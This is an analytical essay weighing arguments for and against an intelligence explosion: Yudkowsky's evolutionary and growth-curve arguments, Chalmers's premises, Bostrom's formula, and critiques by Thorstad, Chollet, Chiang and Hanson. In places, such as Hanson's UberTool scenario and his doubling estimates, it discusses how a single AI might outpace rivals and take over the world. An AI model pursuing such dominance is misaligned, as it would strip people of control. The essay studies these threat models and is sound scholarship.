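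The loop would stall if each improvement to a mind were much harder to find than the one before. Natural selection is the only process known to have improved minds over a long period, and Yudkowsky saw no sign that this progress had slowed. Our ancestors did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Human intelligence also did not require a brain a hundred times the size of a chimpanzee's. The human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex is about six times as large.

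Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2013 that the dates of a few named fossils are weak evidence about intelligence. He pointed instead to a graph of hominid brain sizes, which shows them growing linearly or slightly faster. He also argued that if the later steps had been much harder than the early ones, other species should have nearly caught up. Chimpanzees, for example, would have had time to develop a simple language while our ancestors were developing a complex one. Only one species has general intelligence, whereas millions are poisonous and none of those is far ahead of the rest.

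The argument assumes that selection for intelligence stayed roughly constant. Selection probably became stronger, because the more our ancestors used their brains, the more their success depended on intelligence. In that case, the same progress may have required more and more selection pressure, so returns would have been diminishing even though progress looked steady. Yudkowsky accepted that the pressure had probably risen. He was also shocked by a 2007 claim that human genes had been changing up to a hundred times faster since farming began.

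He answered with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by a small fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a whole population. Spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 770 generations to do so. Reducing the advantage to 0.3 per cent lowers the chance to 0.6 per cent and lengthens the time to about 7,700 generations. Yudkowsky concluded that the evolution of intelligence would almost have stopped if each new brain mutation had been worth far less than the last.

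This shows that the mutations kept helping their carriers have more offspring, but not that they kept adding as much intelligence as before. Someone only slightly cleverer than their rivals may still win most of the mates or arguments. Yudkowsky allowed for this in the case of sexual selection, but thought it took a "baroque interpretation" of the evidence to find diminishing returns. That seems too confident, because brain size is only a rough guide to ability, especially given his own view that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lay in better algorithms rather than larger brains.

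Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, once found it fairly convincing that AI would take off because humans had. But after looking at the details, he came to think that the human leap was partly due to a sharp cultural shift, which would not occur when people train AIs. This matters in their exchange because a one-off gain from culture is little evidence of how much each improvement to a brain is worth.

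Even if brains did not get harder for evolution to improve, minds might still be hard for engineers to improve. Yudkowsky thought the opposite more likely, because engineers can plan ahead. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, since the halfway stages are useless, but an engineer can imagine the finished wheel and build it. This is a good reason to expect engineers to get past some of evolution's obstacles, though they may face others of their own. The hominid record also ends at the human level, where the explosion is supposed to begin.

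### How narrow the keyhole is

A simple family of equations makes it possible to test the keyhole claim:

dy/dt = y^r.

Here y is the AI's capability, which starts at 1, and r expresses how strongly the AI's capability affects its rate of improvement. If r is 1, doubling the capability doubles the rate. If r is less than 1, the rate less than doubles, and if r is more than 1, it more than doubles. The solution, when r is not 1, is

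y = [1 + (1 − r)t]^(1/(1 − r)).

| r | Capability at t = 5 | Time to reach 1,000,000 | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 1,998 | Grows for ever, at a falling percentage rate |
| 0.9 | 58 | 29.8 | Grows for ever, at a falling percentage rate |
| 1 | 148 | 13.8 | Grows exponentially |
| 1.1 | 1,024 | 7.5 | Reaches infinity at t = 10 |

Only the last case is singular growth, meaning growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. When r is between 0 and 1, growth neither stops nor explodes, so a feedback loop alone does not mean that progress must do one or the other.

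Yudkowsky replied to Goetz that the keyhole is a matter of human timescales, and he never claimed that capability would literally become infinite. The equation does not specify a unit of time. With r = 0.9, an AI becomes a million times as capable in about thirty years if the unit is a year, a month if it is a day, and three thousand years if it is a century. Only the thirty-year case would look like a soft takeoff to the people living through it. He observed that most of the universe is far too hot or far too cold for life, and he thought most possible speeds of self-improvement would be similarly unsuitable for humans. He added that one can judge how small a keyhole is without predicting an exact path, as astronomers do when they estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth.

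This is the best defence of the claim, but it needs a reason to think that the AI's pace will be largely independent of ours. One reason is that processors are faster than neurons. But people build the AI and its computers and run many of the experiments, and as long as the loop depends on their work, its pace will stay closer to theirs. People would also experience a fairly wide range of speeds as gradual. They could follow progress with a doubling time of three months, or one of twenty-five years, which is a hundred times as long.

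Goetz also suggested that if the fast phase cannot start until an AI can rewrite a textbook, there might be years or decades of warning. If programmers add cognitive skills one at a time, the AI's self-improvement might also grow gradually.

Yudkowsky also expected extremes because he thought recursion would amplify even small bumps in the path. In these equations, it does so only if r is above 1, when returns are already strong enough for an explosion. Suppose a lucky discovery doubles an AI's capability at the start. By t = 5, an AI with r = 1.1 is about 4.2 times as capable as it would have been without the discovery. With r = 1 it is still twice as capable, and with r = 0.9 the advantage has shrunk to about 1.6 times.

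The hominid evidence, if it carries over, helps narrow the range. If a constant optimiser improves minds at a steady rate, an optimiser that improves itself on the same terms follows dy/dt = y, which is exponential growth. For r to be below 1, minds would have to become harder to improve as they got better, and Yudkowsky found no sign of this up to the human level. But exponential growth can be slow, as it was in Fermi's reactor. The keyhole claim therefore depends mostly on how long each round takes, and fossils provide no evidence of this.

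### The 2013 restatement

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky moved the question from the shape of the loop to the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more an AI can improve its thinking by using the improvements it has already made. In one of the three positions he set out, the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because returns grow only with the logarithm of the work. If 1,000 units of work bring a return of 6.908 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), adding that return to the work raises the next return only to about 6.915, and further rounds barely change it.

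In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI speeds up economic growth, perhaps a lot, but the world economy contributes far more to AI research than any single AI does. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. Yudkowsky himself defended the "intelligence explosion", which needs short rounds and a k well above 1.

Yudkowsky kept the keyhole idea in a milder form. He now wrote of "bottleneck or breakthrough", with a border between them where an AI makes slow but significant progress. He said only that this border "need not be wide", and he expected any AI on it to be moving steadily towards the explosion. That expectation holds in the power-law equations when r is above 1, but when r is below 1 the percentage growth rate falls and the AI moves away from an explosion. He also became less definite about timing, writing that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement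 and superintelligence might last months or years, or days or seconds.

Yudkowsky gave an economic reason for expecting the fast end of the range. An AI that can reinvest its gains will look for investments that bring quick returns. An investment that multiplies its capability by 1.001 every hour will, if the gains compound, multiply it by about 6,300 in a year, which is far better than one that multiplies it by 100 over the same period. An AI would therefore rewrite its software, or rent computers, before it built a chip factory. This holds only while the hourly gains last, and Yudkowsky agreed that changes to the code would eventually reach a ceiling. He thought an AI could become powerful enough to design new technology before that happened.

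He also argued that a slow AI would not refute him, because another project could overtake it. People would keep starting AI projects until one improved quickly, unless every possible route to superintelligence was slow. So the speed of the fastest project matters more than that of a typical one. This makes a rapid takeoff more likely if projects differ widely, but not much more likely if the same obstacle slows them all.

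Good assumed that the explosion would start with a machine better than any human at everything. Yudkowsky thought a much less capable machine could start it. Natural selection produced humans without foresight, though only after trying perhaps 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. Human engineers try far fewer designs and choose them far more intelligently. An AI somewhere in between might start an explosion with less insight than a computer scientist but many more attempts, because it could use every success in its next search. As an upper limit on the ability needed, he suggested an AI as able as von Neumann that ran faster than a person and could do many things at once. If even that AI could not design something better than itself, he reasoned, humans could not either. His median guess was well below this limit and well above an improved compiler.

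Yudkowsky did not regard any of this as settled. He proposed that each side turn its view into explicit growth curves, then state which curves it thought history had ruled out and its other assumptions. This was a considerable step from the 2008 posts because it turned a claim that loops in general must stall or explode into quantities that people could try to measure.

### What deep learning changed

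In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (2008), Yudkowsky also allowed that programmers might push an AI smoothly up to average human ability without its being able to improve itself. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against his view to some degree. He ruled out a self-modifying AI climbing from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stopping. He also ruled out programmers pushing an AI past the smartest humans and the AI then continuing to improve smoothly without ever understanding its own workings or exploding.

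Deep learning took a path much like the one Yudkowsky had called unlikely. Companies made their systems far more capable by training larger networks with more data and computing power, without needing the systems to rewrite themselves. In a September 2021 chat published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky said he had been unpleasantly surprised by "how little architectural complexity is required to start producing generalizing systems". He could now imagine people scaling a system up to human level or beyond without recursive self-improvement. He had once thought self-improvement would be necessary, and had argued to Hanson that it would make fast gains possible. He also found it more plausible than before that AI could stay at such levels for a while before an explosion began.

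He did not take this as a point for Hanson. He thought reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own view was, because simple methods had brought such rapid gains. But rapid gains from scaling show only that AI can advance quickly without a closed loop. They are not evidence that such a loop would run away, so they leave the keyhole claim untested.

In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo criticized the early writings on recursive self-improvement for relying too much on one powerful abstraction and paying too little attention to how messy it becomes in practice. He argued that this had led Yudkowsky to predict a dramatic jump from very little self-improvement to a great deal, with hardly any time in between for people to learn and prepare.

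Soares and Bensinger acknowledged in 2022 that their institute had been slow to recognise how far deep learning might go. They still thought it plausible that the first AIs able to reason generally would become much more capable by working on their own design. They also thought Yudkowsky's argument was supported by AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero does show that a machine can pass the human level quickly in a narrow field. But it did not get better at designing programs like itself, so it provides little evidence about what recursion would do.

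Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. That warning depends on AI becoming far more capable than people, which could happen through scaling, self-improvement or both.

The second outcome he ruled out is now the more relevant one. AI systems in 2026 outperform skilled people at many intellectual tasks, and their makers still choose the goals of the research that improves them. This may already count against his claim, depending on whether such systems are as generally able as the "mild transhuman" he had in mind and how much of their improvement now comes from their own work.

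## Whether a more intelligent AI must be a better designer of AI

An AI could outperform people at most intellectual work and still be no better than they are at designing AI. An intelligence explosion requires both abilities to rise together, at least for many rounds of self-improvement. Good assumed that they would. The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom later tried to justify this assumption, Chalmers with a step-by-step argument and Bostrom with a formula for the growth of intelligence.

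### Chalmers's three premises

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) restates Good's reasoning as three premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion must say where the reasoning goes wrong.

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

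He allowed centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others. All three assume that nothing intervenes, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next system.

He defended the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. AI systems that outperform skilled people at many intellectual tasks have since made this premise much less controversial. The second premise relies on "extendible" methods, which developers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Copying a brain into software is not clearly extendible, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or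 train the system for longer.

The intelligence explosion enters the argument in the third premise. Suppose people build an AI 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If the ability to design AI rises in proportion to intelligence, this AI can design a system 10 per cent more intelligent than the best its makers could design. Its makers could design the AI itself, so the new system can be at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the AI that designed it. The same reasoning applies to each later system. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough to reach it.

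Chalmers called the step from intelligence to design ability the proportionality thesis. He considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument, and thought the best way to oppose the argument might be to show that the thesis is false. In his example of how it could be false, each gain in intelligence is half the previous one, so the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

| Gain in each generation | Intelligence after 10 generations | Generations to double | Generations to reach 100 times |
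|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 per cent | 2.6 | 8 | 49 |
| 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 per cent and so on (10 divided by the generation's number) | 1.33 | About 620 | About 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 per cent and so on (halving) | 1.21 | Never | Never |

In the middle row, intelligence has no upper limit, but no real process could run for that many generations. Diminishing gains can therefore prevent an explosion even without limiting how high intelligence can go.

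The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking increases will reach a limit. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), answered that his definitions exclude such a series, since each generation must exceed its maker by at least a fixed amount. This is correct, but the dispute then becomes whether AIs can keep producing generations that improve by at least that much.

Chalmers's argument would still work if the thesis held for only one type of AI, and for perhaps a hundred generations. Gains must probably shrink eventually, but that does not defeat this weaker version of the thesis.

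Chalmers also offered a version for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. It replaces intelligence with any ability that, as it grows, proportionately increases the ability to create systems that have it. Programming might qualify. Other abilities would then explode only if they rose along with programming, which he found more plausible for science than for happiness. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* similarly notes that the step from intelligence to power is trivial if "intelligence" already means a specific kind of power. If "intelligence" means skill at designing AI, the proportionality thesis is much easier to accept, but it leaves open whether the resulting AI would be good at anything else.

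### The example of Turing

Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis was the example of Alan Turing. He argued that a relatively small advantage in design ability over the average person enabled Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing of importance.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, rejects the example on two grounds. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it is poor evidence about the fiftieth round of self-improvement. Second, it compares design ability rather than intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but far less able to design a computer. Thorstad adds that the gap in design ability may not have been small, and that Turing's machines may have had no ability to design anything.

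These criticisms defeat the example and leave the thesis with little direct support, but they don't show that it is false. The gap between intelligence and design ability doesn't necessarily help the sceptic either, because developers who want an AI that designs AI can train and select it for that skill instead of waiting for the skill to emerge from general intelligence.

### Bostrom's formula

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed that

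rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the quality-adjusted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The formula is true by definition, but it separates two questions that the proportionality thesis combines, namely how good the designer is and how hard the next improvement is to make.

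If optimisation power equals the AI's intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent is twice as good a designer, but the outcome still depends on recalcitrance, which is how hard the AI is to improve.

| Recalcitrance | Growth equation | Time for I to rise from 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = I² | 0.999 (infinite at t = 1) |
| Constant | dI/dt = I | 6.9 |
| Rises as √I | dI/dt = √I | 61 |
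| Rises as I | dI/dt = 1 | 999 |

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) argues against Bostrom that intelligence grows linearly if improvements become harder to find as fast as the AI gets better at finding them. An intelligence explosion therefore doesn't follow even if a more intelligent AI must be a better designer of AI.

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises several reasons Bostrom gave to expect low recalcitrance around the human level, meaning that an AI at that level would be easy to improve. An AI that could read the whole internet quickly might become much more capable. Its owners could buy it far more hardware. If the first human-level AI were a simulated brain, they could improve it by editing software instead of scanning more brains. A single missing insight might also be enough to complete a system that was otherwise ready.

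His remaining reason concerns a system with both a specialised and a general method of solving problems. Suppose the general method is improving fast but still gives worse answers. The system uses the specialised method, so its overall progress looks slow. Once the general method overtakes the specialised one, overall progress suddenly speeds up, although neither method is improving faster than before.

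Thorstad accepts that more data, better hardware and improved brain simulations could help, but sees no reason to think they would help enough. He notes that people already have the Library of Congress, and it has helped them only to a limited extent. He considers the missing insight and the switch to general reasoning possible, but says Bostrom offers no evidence for either.

One participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion objected on more practical grounds that developers would probably use cheap hardware and existing text on the way to human-level AI, so these gains would no longer be available when it arrived. Deep learning has largely followed this course. Companies trained language models on huge amounts of internet text while the models were still far below human ability, which used up much of the gain Bostrom expected from reading.

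Bostrom also expected optimisation power to rise sharply at the "crossover", when an AI's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. The guide uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from this point. If Google's employees spend half a per cent of their working time on web searches, making searches 10 per cent faster saves them 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement arrives only about 1.0005 times as fast. An AI has to do a large share of the research before self-improvement speeds up progress much.

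For his most dramatic scenario, Bostrom assumed that an AI's capability had been doubling every 18 months while people put a constant amount of effort into it. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Suppose that at the crossover the AI begins to contribute as much effort as the people do, and that its contribution then grows with its intelligence. If I is 1 at that point and t is in months,

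dI/dt = kI(1 + I), where k = (ln 2)/18.

Its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and reaches infinity at 18.

Thorstad shows that neither assumption fits the history of computing that Bostrom took them from. The 18-month figure comes largely from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but intelligence does not grow in proportion to the number of transistors. The effort was not constant either. Economists estimate that sustaining Moore's law took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. This defeats Bostrom's argument for falling recalcitrance, but it doesn't rule out fast growth from a large increase in optimisation power, which Bostrom thought could be enough by itself.

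### How much evidence an explosion needs

Thorstad also argues more generally that unusually strong evidence is needed for the extraordinary claim that machine intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is as far above ours as ours is above a mouse's. Growth that accelerates for a time often levels off. A well-known 1960 model projected that world population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing as it had in the past, but it is about eight billion. Thorstad also expects good ideas to become scarcer, and bottlenecks and physical limits to slow the growth of machine intelligence.

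Another objection is that machines' performance rises much more slowly than the computing resources used to produce it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent, and Thorstad thinks few people would believe that they did. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

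Some of this depends on the scale used to measure skill. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, on which each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a rating that rises linearly means exponentially rising odds. Chalmers had noticed that the proportionality thesis can hold on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. The survey is good evidence that more hardware does not bring equal gains in skill, but it can't show whether more skilled AIs design proportionately better ones.

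Critics of Thorstad reply that growth can accelerate despite strongly diminishing returns if research effort grows quickly enough. Suppose recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, while optimisation power rises as I² because progress makes AI researchers both better and more numerous. Then dI/dt = I, which is exponential growth, and if optimisation power rose more steeply, growth would be faster still. Some critics also deny that the claim is extraordinary, because the world economy's growth rate rose over much of history. But economic output is not machine intelligence, so this history makes the claim less surprising without giving it much support.

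Thorstad argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not given good enough reasons to expect one, though he doesn't claim it is impossible. His argument succeeds against Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but it is weaker against a smaller explosion. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", and he mainly disputes the prediction that AI will become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. An AI could far surpass human researchers well before it reached that level.

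### Chollet on bodies, culture and civilisation

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that a mind's abilities depend on its body, upbringing and culture, which limits what improving the mind alone can achieve. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

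Chollet first denied that general intelligence exists. He relied on the "no free lunch" theorem that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. In his view, human intelligence is specialised for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus.

Yudkowsky replied with a simple rule for predicting the flips of a possibly biased coin. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of

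(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

of being heads. After 150 heads and 75 tails, this is about two thirds. The rule can learn any fixed bias, so it is more general than always guessing 73 per cent. A person is more general again, and can spot a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails, where the rule would merely settle on one third. None of these methods helps with flips that have no pattern, and the theorem gives such cases as much weight as all the others. The real world has a great deal of pattern, and people design AI in the real world. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a machine could not be better at it than people.

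Chollet's argument from body and culture is stronger. He doubted that a human brain could control an octopus's body, and observed that children who grow up in the wild do not develop normal human abilities. He concluded that one cannot make an agent arbitrarily intelligent "merely by tuning its brain". In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky granted that every mind needs some experience, but denied that it must need a lot. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed human players in three days without studying their games. Chalmers had answered similar objections differently in 2012, arguing that if bodies and culture matter, developers can give an AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems.

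These replies show that Chollet's argument does not defeat the premise, but the argument still has some force. The program could generate all the experience it needed because Go has exact rules and a definite winner. An AI that designs a new learning method usually has to train something with it to find out whether it works. Self-improvement therefore requires a suitable environment, and this requirement may also limit its speed.

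Chollet also argued that if brains mattered most, people with exceptional IQs would solve the great unsolved problems and gain exceptional power. Yudkowsky answered that people are all very similar compared with the range of possible minds. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times as large as anyone else's, or ten thousand times as fast. The cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but we can't infer from this whether humans can. This is a good answer, but it also weakens Chalmers's use of Turing. If differences between people are a poor guide to what much more intelligent machines could do, they can't support the proportionality thesis either.

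Finally, Chollet argued that civilisation as a whole designs AI. Progress so far has taken billions of people, with their books, mathematics and computers, and he saw no reason why one AI should be able to build a better AI when no single person can. He even claimed that human brains were "never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process".

Yudkowsky pointed out that groups often combine their abilities badly. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together online, with four strong players advising them. Yudkowsky also imagined AI researchers who thought a thousand times as fast but still used ordinary computers, and guessed that progress might speed up fiftyfold. Any speedup would mean that human brains are part of what limits progress.

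A chess game is weak evidence about science, where many people contribute different skills and run different experiments. The thought experiment is more persuasive, even though the figure of fifty is only a guess. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet that recent scientific progress had been linear. He blamed human bureaucracies and did not expect a single unified agent to have the same trouble, but gave no example of one. Chollet's point about civilisation limits the premise, because a single AI slightly more intelligent than a person will not outperform the whole research community. However, it can use everything that community has published, and its owners can run many copies.

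### Chiang on compilers and self-understanding

In March 2021, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang published *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* in the *New Yorker*. He used compilers to show that a program can work on itself without entering an endless cycle of improvement, and argued that intelligent people do not thereby know how to make themselves more intelligent. Like Chollet, he believed that recursive improvement happens in civilisation rather than in individuals. *Until Its Time Comes*, written in response, rejects his conclusion but mostly agrees with him about civilisation.

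The compiler example shows that a program need not keep improving just because it can process its own code. But a compiler, unlike an AI that does research, never invents a new optimisation, so it has no design ability to increase. The human example is also open to doubt. People may have failed to make themselves cleverer because they cannot edit their brains, make copies and compare the results, rather than because they lack insight.

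A more serious worry is that more intelligent minds may be harder to understand. Yampolskiy observes that a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works. He suggests that as an AI becomes more complex, it might need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself, and could lose the ability to analyse itself. In Bostrom's formula, this might mean that recalcitrance rises as eᴵ, where I is intelligence. If optimisation power equals I, intelligence then takes about 2,500 units of time to grow from 1 to 10, compared with 2.3 units if recalcitrance stays at 1.

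The engineer Igor Aleksander claimed that designing a system more intelligent than a person would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution might produce intelligence by a different route. Deep learning has borne this out, since developers have built very capable systems without understanding most of what happens inside them. An AI could do the same if it could test its designs well enough to recognise the better ones.

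Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve a problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all. But this counts a program as able to solve anything it could eventually learn to solve. In that sense, a child who will one day learn calculus can already solve calculus problems. Even if we accept this definition, the rewritten program may solve the next problem far sooner than the original would have.

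A theorem by Matt Mahoney, which Yampolskiy also describes, concerns an AI that rewrites itself without receiving new information. Anyone who has the first version and knows the number of rewrites can reproduce the latest version by running the process again, so a million rewrites add only about 20 bits of information, enough to record the number of rewrites. Benthall reaches a similar conclusion about prediction. An agent can calculate more accurately or quickly only up to a limit, and it has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions without evidence. To improve further, it needs better data from outside.

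Yet an AI can gain a great deal of skill from very little information. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player at Go using only the game's short rules and a large amount of computation. Facts about the world are different, because no amount of thinking will reveal the result of an experiment that nobody has done. An AI that designs AI is better placed than most scientists here, since it can run many of its experiments on a computer if it has enough computing power.

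## Hanson's case for gradual growth shared across many projects

Robin Hanson based much of his case against Yudkowsky on the point that an AI good at designing AI would probably have rivals, which could learn from its successes. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from 2008 and several later exchanges. Both men thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and matter enormously. They disagreed about whether a single AI could go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the book, Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

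Hanson's view is gradual only by comparison with Yudkowsky's. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to one of his later posts, quotes his forecast that, if past trends continue, the world economy will probably go through a transition of about a decade sometime in the next few centuries, and may then double every few months or faster. It now doubles about every fifteen years, so doubling every three months would be sixty times as fast. Hanson expects this growth to spread through the whole economy rather than happen inside one project.

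### Testing ideas on familiar cases

Hanson thought it was far too easy to invent concepts that seem to explain a distant event, because the event provides no evidence against them. He wanted to test concepts on familiar cases before applying them to unfamiliar ones. Suppose an astronomer proposes a new kind of matter to explain the vast empty regions of the universe. She should look for this matter nearby, or try to make some, before she relies on the theory.

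Hanson thought Yudkowsky's ideas about optimisation and recursion had not passed such a test. Economists had spent decades comparing their theories of growth with data, so he preferred to start from those. He also looked at the three events that had suddenly and lastingly raised growth rates: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He called them weak evidence, but thought they gave some idea of how often such jumps happen and how widely the gains spread. He granted that an AI able to change its own design would be something new, but pointed out that dozens of new factors had affected growth over the last few million years, and there had been only three jumps.

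Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could have predicted human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson admitted that perhaps nobody could. Yudkowsky then asked him to imagine that the computers of 1970 could already run a researcher as able as a human. He asked whether chips would have improved at the same pace over the following decades if the researchers had run on the latest chips.

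Hanson cited his own growth model, in which machines do human work. Yudkowsky objected that the model made workers cheaper but never faster, and asked how many new assumptions one could add to a standard model before it was as untested as Yudkowsky's own ideas. Hanson answered that economists usually start with a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. He accepted that a model could treat researchers' speed separately.

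This exchange shows a limit of Hanson's rule. Economists have tested their models on economies in which all researchers think at about the same speed. Those tests provide little evidence about what happens when researchers become a thousand times faster, so applying the models to AI also requires extrapolating beyond the cases they were tested on.

### Engelbart and the company that improves its own tools

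Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another and plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan could work, and why a small team's AI should be more likely to succeed than UberTool.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much, because good tools also depend on thousands of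 small insights from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project was "insufficiently recursive". Its tools left their users' brains unchanged, and the team depended on the outside world for nearly all the technology it used. If a team produces 1 per cent of the progress it relies on, becoming 50 per cent more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5 per cent. A project has to produce most of that progress itself to pull ahead of the world. Yudkowsky thought an AI could do this by taking over more and more of the thinking that outside engineers do.

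His reply explains Engelbart's failure well, but it also sets a demanding condition for AI companies, which buy their chips from other firms and build on methods that other researchers have published. If a company produces a fifth of the progress it depends on, and AI doubles the productivity of its staff, its overall progress speeds up by only 20 per cent. If its rivals gain the same AI tools, it may not pull ahead at all.

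### Loops that add up to exponential growth

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to explode, because its progress would feed back into itself. Hanson replied that economies contain many such feedback loops. A larger population contains more inventors, whose inventions can support a still larger population. Cheaper transport lets firms sell to bigger markets, which can support specialised firms that make transport cheaper again. Someone who studied one of these loops by itself could predict runaway growth, but dozens operate at once, and Hanson observed that the economy as a whole usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

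The toy model in which intelligence and knowledge speed each other up can also behave this way if returns diminish. The two quantities, X and Y, both start at 1, and each grows at a rate that depends on their product.

| Growth rate of both X and Y | Size of each at time 5 | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| XY | None, because both reach infinity at time 1 | Explodes |
| (XY)^0.5 | 148 | Grows exponentially |
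| (XY)^0.4 | 32 | Grows for ever, at a falling percentage rate |

X and Y help each other in every row, but returns diminish more strongly in the lower rows. Hanson expected diminishing returns mainly because people make the easiest improvements first. He thought an explosion would require a feedback loop much stronger than everything holding it back.

Hanson compared Yudkowsky's argument to a start-up's business plan. The founders examine many possible models of demand and find that sales either stay tiny or soar. They conclude that even a 0.1 per cent chance of soaring sales justifies the investment. Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments ever return billions, however many models predict it. Yudkowsky answered that Google and Microsoft exist, so no general law prevents such growth.

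Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on what made a loop recursive. Yudkowsky required the final output to improve a process near the start of the chain, as when minds design minds. Hanson thought his transport example also contained a new feedback loop. His examples show that a loop by itself is weak evidence for an explosion. But human brains stayed much the same in all of these examples, so the examples provide little evidence about how strong the loop would be if the inventors also improved.

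### Architecture, content and the theory of cities

Hanson thought the dispute depended on how much of a mind's ability comes from its architecture rather than its content. He defined architecture as a system's most important and least modular features, and content as its many small, modular ones. A new learning algorithm would usually count as architecture, and the facts and skills an AI learns with it as content. One brilliant discovery could put a project far ahead if architecture matters most. But if content matters most, progress requires accumulating a lot of it, and projects that share what they have will usually beat one that works alone.

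Hanson made the same point with a comparison to cities. By one estimate, the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because of how people had organised the city, which nobody fully understands. Hanson imagined geniuses discovering a deep theory of cities, designing a far better city, and using the profits to improve the theory until they could conquer the world. He argued that nobody worries about this because nobody expects a sudden insight to replace all the details that make a city work.

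In 2011 Hanson gave more reasons to doubt that powerful architectural insights were common. Experienced AI researchers had told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. He attributed most recent successes to cheaper hardware and to combining many small contributions, as IBM had done with Watson, the program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Like Baum, he thought culture rather than architecture could explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees, since chimpanzees could not copy human discoveries well enough to keep up.

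Hanson also calculated how much an AI could gain from a series of deep insights. If there were twenty, and each made the AI twice as effective and helped it find the next, together they would multiply its effectiveness by 2²⁰, or about a million. Hanson considered this "nowhere near enough" for an AI to take over the world. He measured capability by something like economic output, so an AI would have to be about ten billion times as capable as one person to match the world's roughly ten billion people. That would take 34 doublings even if the AI started level with a person, and it would start out less capable than that.

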